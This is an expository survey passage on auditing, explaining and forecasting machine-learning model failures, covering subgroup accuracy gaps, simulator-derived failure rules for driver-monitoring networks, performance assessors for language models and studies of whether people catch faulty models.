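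Much larger audits are possible where labeled data are plentiful. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. A clustering method divided the images into 15 groups, the smallest with 223 images. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, with a margin of error of at most six percentage points for any group. In 11 groups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the other images.

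### A confirmed association is not a cause

Suppose that the stop-sign detector misses 80% of distant signs and no near ones, whatever the weather. The original figures for rainy nights could then have arisen like this:

| Photographs | Near signs | Distant signs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night and rain | 20, none missed | 60, of which 48 missed | 60% |
| Everything else | 855, none missed | 65, of which 52 missed | 5.7% |

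Rain and darkness have no effect on the detector in this example, yet the slice "night and rain" has a lift of 54 points and would pass any of the checks above. It would also predict the error rate on new rainy nights, as long as the share of distant signs stayed the same. Training the detector on more photographs of nearby signs in the rain would not change how many signs it misses.

In medical imaging, for example, models that diagnose chest X-rays perform differently for men and women, and researchers had suspected that biological differences were the cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) presents evidence that the gap comes instead from the models' reliance on chest drains, which are not equally common in the two sexes. Developers can therefore try to stop the model from relying on drains, rather than force equal performance for men and women, which often only lowers performance for the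 group that had been doing better.

Differences in how common a disease is can also produce a gap in accuracy between groups. The model that Bissoto and colleagues tested detected 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly cleared 94% of the other images. With those same rates in every one of their 15 groups, its accuracy would still have ranged from about 90% in the group where 8% of images showed an enlarged heart to 65% in the group where 61% did. That is close to the full range of accuracy they observed. This doesn't fully explain the gaps, because the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected also varied between groups, from 10% to 98%. Some gaps remained unexplained even with dozens of recorded attributes. In two groups with similar profiles, both characterized by medical devices in the image, the model detected 39% and 15% of enlarged hearts.

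*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups contain different kinds of cases. It recommends that evaluators state their causal assumptions and then compare the groups after weighting the cases to make the groups similar. For the stop signs, this means comparing signs at the same distance on rainy nights and at other times, which reduces the lift to zero.

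Weighting works only for recorded factors. It can also fail if data collection depends on the outcome. For example, if cars upload footage from rainy nights only after the driver brakes hard, the data will contain too many misses in the rain, and no one will be able to tell from the footage. Automated diagnosis has similar limits. Roy and colleagues used artificial data to test a program that identifies the source of a disparity. It was right in all 144 cases when given the correct features to examine, but when given the wrong ones, it missed all 48 disparities that came from the model and gave no warning.

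A counterfactual experiment is more direct. An engineer can photograph the same sign from the same distance on a dry day and a rainy night, and run the detector on both images. Repeating this for many signs and distances would show whether rain, distance or both make the detector fail.

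## Turning failures into rules about operating conditions

Photographing the same stop sign in many kinds of weather takes a long time. In a simulator, an engineer can change only the rain or the light by adjusting a number. The simulator also supplies the correct answer for every image because it generated the scene. Companies that train networks partly on simulated images therefore already have a way to state failure conditions as numbers.

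Safety engineers want failure conditions stated in numbers so that they can estimate how often those conditions will arise and how much harm the error could do. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that misjudges a driver's gaze when the head turns by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. The harm varies a lot between errors. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) points out that a bag in a child seat may only set off a false alarm, while a misread gaze can hide the fact that the driver isn't watching the road.

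### Heat maps as raw material

People usually find such conditions by looking through all the failing images for something they share, which is slow and error-prone. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, a program that sorts the images into groups first. The researchers developed it with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors.

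HUDD computes heat maps for every failing image with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output and works backward, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons in the layer below according to how much they contributed. The result is a heat map of every layer, including the inner ones, which tend to ignore irrelevant details such as the background. For images $a$ and $b$, HUDD measures the distance between their heat maps $H^a$ and $H^b$ in a given layer:

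$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(H^a_{ij} - H^b_{ij}\big)^2}$$

For each layer, HUDD merges nearby images into larger and larger groups, then keeps the layer that gives the tightest groups. It uses the heat maps, which each explain a single output, only to group the failures, so nobody has to interpret them. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and works out what they have in common. If the images are borderline cases, *HUDD* (2022), a paper about the tool, suggests countermeasures such as a second camera at a different angle.

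Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks. It produced between 14 and 20 groups of failing images for five of them and 71 for the sixth, which locates points on seven parts of the face. An engineer who looked at five images per group would see between 1.5% and 23% of the failing images. For a network that classifies gaze direction, one group showed eyes whose pupils were barely visible, and others showed gazes close to the border between two labels. Another group showed eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the network had no label for. The network had given these images several different wrong labels, so sorting the failures by output would have separated them.

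The researchers checked the groups using three networks tested on simulated images, where they knew every setting. They listed values that they expected to cause errors, such as the angles at the borders between gaze labels. They counted a group as explained if a relevant setting varied at most half as much within the group as among all failures and its average was close to one of these values. This held for 13 of 15 groups for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose and 8 of 14 for drowsiness. The standard was lenient, because "close" covered half of all possible angles for gaze angle. Like CB-SLICE's clusters, the groups don't give an error rate.

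Heat maps may not be the best basis for grouping. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) notes that comparing them can take a lot of computation for large layers, and introduces a version that groups images by appearance. Attaoui and colleagues then compared 99 combinations of methods on failures with planted causes. They measured each group's purity, the largest share of its images with the same planted cause. Without fine-tuning, methods that used general image features had a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for those that used heat maps or autoencoders (networks that compress images). Heat maps can miss causes that affect the whole image. For example, two blurred faces with shadows in different places may get quite different heat maps. But the comparison put heat maps at a disadvantage, because in four of the six networks every planted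 cause affected the whole image (noise, blur, darkness or a change of scale).

Rare causes were harder to find than common ones. One of the best combinations produced a nearly pure group for every common cause but for only 85% of the rare ones. The weakest of the eight finalists did so for 77% of the common causes and 34% of the rare ones. A cause counted as rare if it accounted for less than 18% of the failing images, and a dangerous condition could easily be much rarer.

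### From a group of failures to a rule

Even with a good group, an engineer may notice that all the heads are turned left and miss that the failures also require light from a certain angle. The 2022 paper by Fahmy and colleagues introduced SEDE, which turns each group into an explicit rule. It has four steps:

1. Group the failing photographs with HUDD.
2. Search the simulator for images that resemble each group, including some on which the network fails and some on which it succeeds.
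3. Learn which simulator settings separate the failures from the successes.
4. Generate new images that fit the rules, and retrain the network on them.

The second step uses genetic algorithms. Each candidate image is a list of simulator settings, and the program repeatedly mixes and alters 25 candidates and keeps the better ones. The first of three searches looks for images that belong to the group but otherwise differ from one another. It tries to make this score as low as possible for each image $i$:

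$$F(i) = \begin{cases} s(i) & \text{if } d(i) \le 1\\ d(i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $d(i)$ is the distance between the image's heat map and that of the group's most central photograph, divided by the group's radius. An image belongs to the group if $d(i)$ is at most 1. $s(i)$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the image's settings are to those of the nearest other candidate. Any image outside the group scores worse than any image inside it, so the search first moves into the group and then spreads out across different settings. If it didn't spread out, all the candidates might happen to have blue eyes, and the rule might then mention eye color.

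A second search finds a failing image close to each of these candidates. For each failing image, a third search finds an image with nearly the same settings that the network gets right. These pairs show where in the range of settings the network starts to fail. The three searches took about 80 hours per group with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

For the third step, SEDE uses PART, a program that learns an ordered list of rules. PART builds a small decision tree, keeps the branch that covers the most examples as a rule, sets those examples aside and starts again with the rest. Fahmy and colleagues give this example for head pose, where the first rule that fits an image decides the prediction:

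1. If the head turns more than 50.34° to the person's left, the network fails.
2. If it turns less than 13.34°, the network succeeds.
3. If it tilts more than 60° and turns more than 30°, the network fails.
4. If it tilts 60° or less, the network succeeds.
5. Otherwise, the network fails.

Simplified, the list means that the network fails if the head turns more than 50.34° to the left, or if it turns at least 13.34° and also tilts more than 60°. SEDE itself leaves the rules in a longer, harder-to-read form that joins each one to the negation of those before it.

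PART omits any setting that doesn't separate failures from successes. For example, if everyone in both sets of images is looking up, the rules won't include that. SEDE therefore adds each omitted setting's range among the failing images. These ranges show where the search found failures, but they aren't evidence that looking up contributes to them.

### How well the rules worked

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks for monitoring drivers. Two classify head pose, and one locates 27 points on the face. All three were trained mainly on simulated faces before the researchers fine-tuned them on photographs. SEDE produced rules for 26 of the 31 groups of failures. For each rule, the researchers generated 500 new simulated images with random settings within the rule's ranges.

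| Network | Simulator settings | Groups with a rule | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images that fit a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 13 | 7 of 10 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 23 | 10 of 11 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Points on the face | 13 | 9 of 10 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower than on random images for 25 of the 26 rules, and at least 20 percentage points lower for 16 of them. PART learned each rule from at most 50 images, so it could easily have picked up coincidences. The new images are good evidence that most of the rules don't reflect coincidences. The results don't show what share of the failures the rules cover together.

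For the fourth step, the researchers added 50 images per group to the training data and measured accuracy on real photographs. They compared SEDE's images with the same number of random simulated images and with simulated images that HUDD picked for their similarity to the groups.

| Network | Before retraining | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
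| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Points on the face | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

The comparison with random images is important because extra training data often helps, whatever it contains. In the 2020 experiments, retraining with HUDD raised one network's accuracy by 30 points, but the better of two simpler methods raised it by 29. SEDE's lead of 6 to 10 points over the better alternative is more convincing and suggests the rules also capture something about real photographs.

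The size of the gains is less certain. SEDE derived its rules from failures in the same test photographs that the researchers used to measure the improvement. They also retrained each network three times and kept the version that did best on those photographs. All the test photographs for head pose showed one person, so those results provide little evidence about other drivers.

### Between the simulator and the road

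The accuracy figures for the rules come entirely from simulated images, and the networks failed at very different rates on photographs. The first head-pose network failed on 13% of random simulated images and 48% of photographs. The mix of poses may explain part of this gap, but some of the real failures probably have causes that the simulated faces lack. The network that locates points on the face failed on 57% of the simulated images and 20% of the photographs, so some of its rules may describe failures that would never occur with real drivers. The head-pose photographs came with measured head angles, so the rules could have been at least partly checked on real images.

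A rule can include only conditions that the simulator has settings for. For one group of failures, SEDE generated images with matching heat maps, but none made the network fail, so a similar heat map doesn't guarantee a similar outcome. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that jewelry, which their simulator cannot draw, caused the original failures. For four other groups, all from the simulator with 13 settings, SEDE found no matching images.

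Rules about simulator settings could miss serious problems when the simulator lacks a relevant setting. In the HUDD experiments, some groups of the drowsiness detector's failures showed people with thin, almond-shaped eyes, a feature that no simulator setting controlled. A person looking at the images could see this shared feature, but a rule about the settings could not express it. If the detector works less well for drivers with this eye shape, the rules would not include that problem.

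The simulator can also create failures that have no equivalent on the road. Attaoui and colleagues assigned likely causes to 283 of the drowsiness detector's failures on simulated images. In 279 of them, the image was unrealistic, with the pupil mostly behind an eyelid. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) proposes learning rules for this kind of failure as well, so testers can avoid invalid inputs. In case studies of networks and of systems that combine software with physical machinery, its best method learned models with an average accuracy of 83%.

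More realistic images may narrow the gap. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Briand, 2024) used a generative network to make simulated scenes look real before testing a model that outlines objects. Retraining on these images improved accuracy more than the alternatives did. This improves appearance, but a rule still can't include a property that the simulator doesn't control.

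### Driving and landing

SEDE requires the correct output for every image. The correct output is easy to define for a head angle, but a driving system often has several acceptable ways to handle a junction. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same system. Its program, CoCoMagic, runs both versions on pairs of simulated scenarios that differ in one respect, such as the weather or an extra pedestrian. The tester states in advance how the driving should change between the two scenarios, for example that the car should not speed up when it starts to rain. A genetic search looks for pairs where one version violates this expectation much more than the other.

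CoCoMagic starts its search from recorded operating data and penalizes scenarios that stray far from it, to keep them realistic. A program called RuleFit then turns the results into rules. It takes candidate rules from decision trees, gives each a weight in a linear model and drops most of them. The remaining rules describe the conditions under which the update changed the system's behavior. Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested the method on Interfuser, a driving system, in the Carla simulator. CoCoMagic works well for checking whether an update has broken something, but it can overlook a condition in which both versions fail equally badly.

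In aviation, engineers state operating conditions as numbers. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset for automatic landing, covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 meters before the runway threshold, at most 3° to either side and between 1.8° and 5.2° vertically. These ranges are part of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. A rule learned from failures could use the same measurements to exclude some of these approaches, such as those more than 2° off-center at long range. Weather is harder to treat this way. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) limits its runway detector to "clear daylight" without fog, but a rule about visibility in meters would need a more exact definition than that.

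### Rules that caught nothing

Without a simulator, engineers may have very few failures to learn from. Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, tried to learn rules for different kinds of failure in the Linux operating system. This raises the same statistical problem as learning rules from a machine-learning model's failures. They used recordings of runs on a computer with deliberately injected faults, with 371 measurements taken every second. Only 42 of the runs they learned from ended in failure.

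Their program trained many small decision trees on the measurements before and after each fault. It turned the branches into rules, kept those that covered enough runs with few exceptions, and then checked them on all the runs.

| Type of failure | Failed runs | Result at audit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 16 | Caught 67%, but only 26% of alarms were correct |
| CPU | 11 | Caught none |
| Kernel | 6 | Caught none |
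| Hang | 3 | Caught none |
| Crash | 6 | No stable rule to audit |

The rules for CPU, kernel and hang failures had looked stable in training. Dória and Campos conclude that the thresholds in these rules were too rigid for failures that vary from run to run, and that the memory rules had captured general signs of stress.

The small number of failures probably made this worse. An irrelevant measurement has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of separating the three hangs from the other 39 failures with a single threshold. But with 371 measurements, several ways of summarizing each, and rules that combine them, a program has a good chance of finding a perfect rule by luck. Three hangs are also too few to test such a rule properly, whereas SEDE could generate 500 new images to test each rule.

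The same study had much more success with the simpler task of detecting failures. A detector that measured how far the system had drifted from its healthy state caught 91% and 94% of failures under two workloads absent from its training data. It raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of healthy runs, but it identified the right type of failure in only 34% and 47% of the cases it caught.

Dória and Campos also left each type of failure out of the training data in turn and tested a classifier on it. The classifier got all 42 wrong because it could only choose among the types it was trained on. It often repeated the same mistake, labeling 88% of the memory failures as kernel failures and 82% of the CPU failures as crashes. An engineer facing a new kind of failure could therefore keep getting the same wrong diagnosis, unless the system can also answer "none of these."

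## Predicting failure before the model answers

A failure condition such as "night and rain" gives the same estimate of the chance of failure for every case it covers. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model would rather have an estimate for their particular task before the model runs, so they can hand the task to a person or another model if the risk is too high.

An assessor provides such an estimate. It is a second model that learns from the first model's past results to predict how likely the first model is to succeed on a new task. To build one for the stop-sign detector, an engineer could record the light, weather and distance for each test photograph, along with whether the detector found the sign, and train a standard classifier on these records.

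The hard part is choosing features that remain meaningful across tasks. A language model may get a chemistry problem and then a contract to summarize, and no obvious list of conditions covers both.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each task by what it demands of whoever attempts it. The paper uses 18 scales: 11 for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five for fields of knowledge, one for how unusual the task is and one for how long it takes. The scales run from 0 to "5 or more." As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve a task at level $l$, so about one in 100 can solve a task at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. A separate number gives the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

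OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. It used a written rubric for each scale, with three sample tasks per level. Five members of the team also rated 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

The same questions then give the model's ability on each scale:

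1. Run the model on all the questions.
2. At each level of the scale, keep only the questions that have no higher demand on any other scale.
3. Calculate the share that the model gets right at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve.
4. Read off the level where the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability.

With ability $a$, the chance of success at demand level $d$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}}$$

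where $k$ sets how steeply the curve falls. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. This is not a safe limit, since the model fails half the time at that level. But unlike average accuracy, it doesn't depend on the mix of questions. The model got 62% of the selected science questions right, and adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would push that below 40% without changing its ability.

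Ability scores above 5 are less certain. The fit includes an artificial point at level 20, where success is assumed to be zero, and this point carries half the weight. The score of a model that still solves many level-5 questions therefore depends partly on this artificial point.

The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile. An example of how the profile is used starts with a puzzle that gives four statements about how groups A to E overlap and asks what follows about A and E. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a puzzle might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for reasoning about other minds. The other numbers in this example are invented, following the pattern of their four-ability example.

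| Scale | Puzzle's demand | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | 1 |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 4 |
| Reasoning about other minds | 0 | 2 |

The model's logical reasoning is two levels too low for the puzzle, so if $k$ is 1.5, its chance of success is about 5%. Comparing averages would suggest success instead, because the model's average ability (2.25) is higher than the puzzle's average demand (1.25). The profile also gives a reason for the predicted failure, which an engineer can test with a counterfactual experiment. On an equally wordy puzzle that needs only level-1 logic, the model's chance of success should rise to about 82%. If the model still fails most such puzzles, weak logic was not the whole explanation.

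### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models: six from OpenAI (from the old Babbage-002 to o1), five Llama 3 models, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. For their main forecasts, they trained a separate assessor for each model instead of comparing profiles with demands. Each assessor is a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) that uses a question's 19 ratings and is trained on the model's past results. For comparison, they trained one forest on averaged word embeddings, which roughly represent a question's vocabulary, and fine-tuned a small Llama model to make forecasts from the question's text.

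They report two measures, AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and the actual success rate among questions with similar forecasts. Both are needed because a forecaster that always gives the model's average accuracy is well calibrated on familiar tasks but has an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows AUROC followed by calibration error, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

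| Questions from | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did. But it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip once the questions had ratings. The ratings had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the vocabulary-based forecasts for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing, probably because the words that were associated with success in the old benchmarks were spurious cues.

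The ratings also lost accuracy on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason at length before answering. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to gaps in the data, including a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. The results for GPT-4o may also be inflated, because it rated the questions itself and the team removed the questions, about 12% of the total, on which two automatic graders disagreed about its answers.

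Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that a newer version of the study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still lists the original set of questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the new version, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 version, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate. The 88% may be an AUROC instead, since the 2025 AUROCs for these two models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87.

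### Reading the model's activations

Demand ratings describe only the task. A probe uses the model's own activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded these numbers just before the model began to answer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of success. It learns the weights from questions where the outcome is known.

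The table shows AUROCs, averaged over three sets of math problems, for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three settings for reasoning effort. The most common answer in five attempts counted as the model's answer.

| Reasoning effort | Correct answers | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
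| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned more, it got more answers right, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones. This is likely partly because the model does more of the work after the probe takes its reading. The nonlinear probe did better at high effort, so some of the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum misses.

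The comparison with word frequencies matters because a probe may partly be recognizing the type of question. For one small coding model, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, but word frequencies reached 0.86. For another, word frequencies did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81).

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 competition problems whose difficulty for students was known. Probes predicted this difficulty much better (rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). With more reasoning effort, the correlation between the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. This is a concern for demand scales, whose levels are based on how many people could solve a task, and may partly explain why the scales did worse for o1 on new benchmarks.

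Forecasts of this quality can already save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues sent each question to a model likely to solve it at low cost, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on one math benchmark at 70% lower cost. A bad forecast there usually leads to one wrong answer or some wasted computation, but it could do far more harm if it decided whether a person checks a medical dose.

### Asking the model

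The simplest signal is a model's own rating of how it will do. Researchers usually ask for its confidence, which tends to be too high. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) also asked 12 models to rate other things, including the effort a task took and their ability to do it. The tasks came from 38 sets in eight domains. The best single rating, usually effort or ability, had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence.

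But the models gave these ratings after answering, so the ratings are not forecasts. In a separate test on hard tasks, six models could decline a question after reflecting on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer. This rose to 39.4% when it first considered the effort required, and to 41.5% when it considered effort, ability and confidence.

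The benefit varied a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best, because it hardly ever declined questions it would have got wrong. Its ratings were still informative, as were those of the open models, so a developer might get more from the ratings by setting a cutoff than by letting the model decide whether to answer.

A model's ratings of how well it will do on a whole type of task are less useful. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of prediction tasks, such as estimating a person's income from survey answers, and asked how well they would do. The ratings were fairly unreliable. The amount a model's predictions varied from person to person was a better sign, and a user can measure it without knowing any correct answers. Models that fail at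 such tasks often give nearly the same prediction for everyone.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in single predictions could identify its errors. AUROCs ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9 and were lower on tasks where the model was less accurate, which is where users most need a warning.

### Forecasts with and without reasons

A probe can predict that a model will fail without explaining why. Its weights apply to thousands of activations that have no agreed meaning, and tools that describe activations in words only partly solve this problem. A low predicted probability of a correct answer is enough reason to send a question to a person, but a developer can't use it to work out what to fix, and a certifier can't use it to decide which uses to exclude.

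A demand profile gives a reason for a predicted failure, but an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the reason is right. The published accuracy comes from the random forests, which never use the ability profiles. Some demands also tend to rise together. The scale for learning and abstraction has correlations above 0.8 with two others, so a failure that seems to come from weak abstraction could have another cause. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales alone gave comparably accurate forecasts, so the accuracy can't confirm that the other 12 matter. Testing the reason requires changing one demand and running the model again. Zhou and colleagues say their method makes this kind of analysis possible, but their evidence is about prediction.

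### When the task or the model changes

A model's performance on one task may be a poor predictor of its performance on another task in the same field. Ren and colleagues took 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine and finance and made 316 prediction tasks by choosing different columns to predict. For GPT-4o-mini, many datasets had both tasks with an AUROC above 0.9 and tasks where it did worse than guessing. Differences between tasks within the same dataset accounted for 81% of the variation in its performance, and the rest was between datasets.

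Some columns are harder for any method to predict, so Ren and colleagues divided the model's AUROC by that of a conventional program trained on the correct answers. The share of variation that lay between datasets then rose to 53%. The model is therefore better at some subjects than others, but anyone who needs a reliable prediction for a particular column has to test the model on that column.

Combining easy items can also create a hard task. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) selected items that every model in their comparison got right one at a time, such as deciding whether a movie review was positive. They asked 16 models to process many items at once and report a total. Success rates dropped noticeably above 200 items and were below 20% for every model at 2,000. The number of items mattered more than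 the length of the text. A model with 99.9% accuracy on each item and independent errors would get all 2,000 right only 14% of the time. An assessor has to rate the whole batch as one task, because if it rated the reviews separately, it would predict success on each and miss the failure on the batch.

A new model needs a new assessor, because the old one learned from another model's mistakes. The question ratings can be reused, so the developer only has to run the new model on the questions. But the more questions a model gets right, the fewer failures its assessor has to learn from. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored below 75%, and o1 already got 84% of the final set right. They propose a second rubric to divide the top level into levels 5 to 10.

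### Rare harmful behavior

All these forecasts concern wrong answers, which are common enough to learn from. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 tasks, and a forecaster flags 90% of those tasks and 5% of the harmless ones. In a million tasks, it would flag nine dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only one warning in roughly 5,600 would be correct. The forecaster would also be hard to train because a test of 16,000 tasks would probably contain no example of the behavior.

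A model can also behave harmfully without lacking ability. It may be able to refuse a dangerous request and still comply. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore adds propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. It assigns each task a range on a scale from −3 to +3, and the model should succeed if its propensity is inside that range. For example, a model that tends to answer without enough information will fail on questions that have no answer in the text, even if it reads well.

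Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, report that adding this tendency to the 18 demands improved forecasts on benchmarks where half the questions were unanswerable, but that propensities were irrelevant to many other tasks. They extend the method from four propensities to 28, including risk aversion and the need for power. One language model wrote 8,376 test questions with an intended range of levels for each, and another rated the questions without seeing that range. The ranges matched exactly for 31% of the questions, and both ends were within one level for 83%. This comparison checks the questions, which Romero and colleagues have not yet used to measure any AI system's propensities.

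Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address rarity directly. A model's output varies when it gets the same query repeatedly, so each query has some probability $p$ of producing the harmful behavior, even if no one has seen it happen. Over $n$ queries, the chance of at least one harmful output is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If every query has a one-in-a-million probability $p$ of producing the behavior, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a million queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

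In practice, a few queries are much riskier than the rest. Jones and colleagues measure $p$ for each test query, convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extending the line gives the expected risk of the worst query in a much larger set. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a $p$ of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least 0.1%. The line predicts about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

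One test of the method used queries asking for instructions to make dangerous substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. Using 100 to 1,000 test queries, the method predicted the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error, and a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries did so 72% of the time.

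The average error was a factor of about 50, and 28% of the forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, that 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (on a logarithmic scale). For most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, because sampling enough full answers would have taken a lot of compute.

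The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the model will get in use. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks that assumption, as does a new group of users with different requests. The forecast also doesn't identify the conditions under which the model fails. A developer who learns that the worst of 100,000 queries will probably cause a failure 2% of the time still has to find out what the riskiest queries have in common before blocking them or training the model to refuse them.

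## Whether people catch a failing model

A heat map or a stated failure condition can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. A developer has to reject or repair a faulty model before release, and an overseer such as a doctor has to overrule its wrong outputs once it is in use. Researchers have studied both tasks, mostly by comparing people who get an explanation with people who see only the model's predictions.

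### Rejecting a faulty model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a model predicted, and heat maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. Some of the models had planted faults. The table shows the median ratings for a sound model and two faulty ones.

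| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on a spurious cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They would probably have rejected it without heat maps. In a separate comparison, the maps for mislabeled training examples looked much like those from a model trained on the correct labels.

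Heat maps are more useful when a model relies on a spurious cue, because its predictions can be right as long as the cue is present. Most testers said this model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended selling it. When the maps came from Integrated Gradients, it got the same median rating as the sound model.

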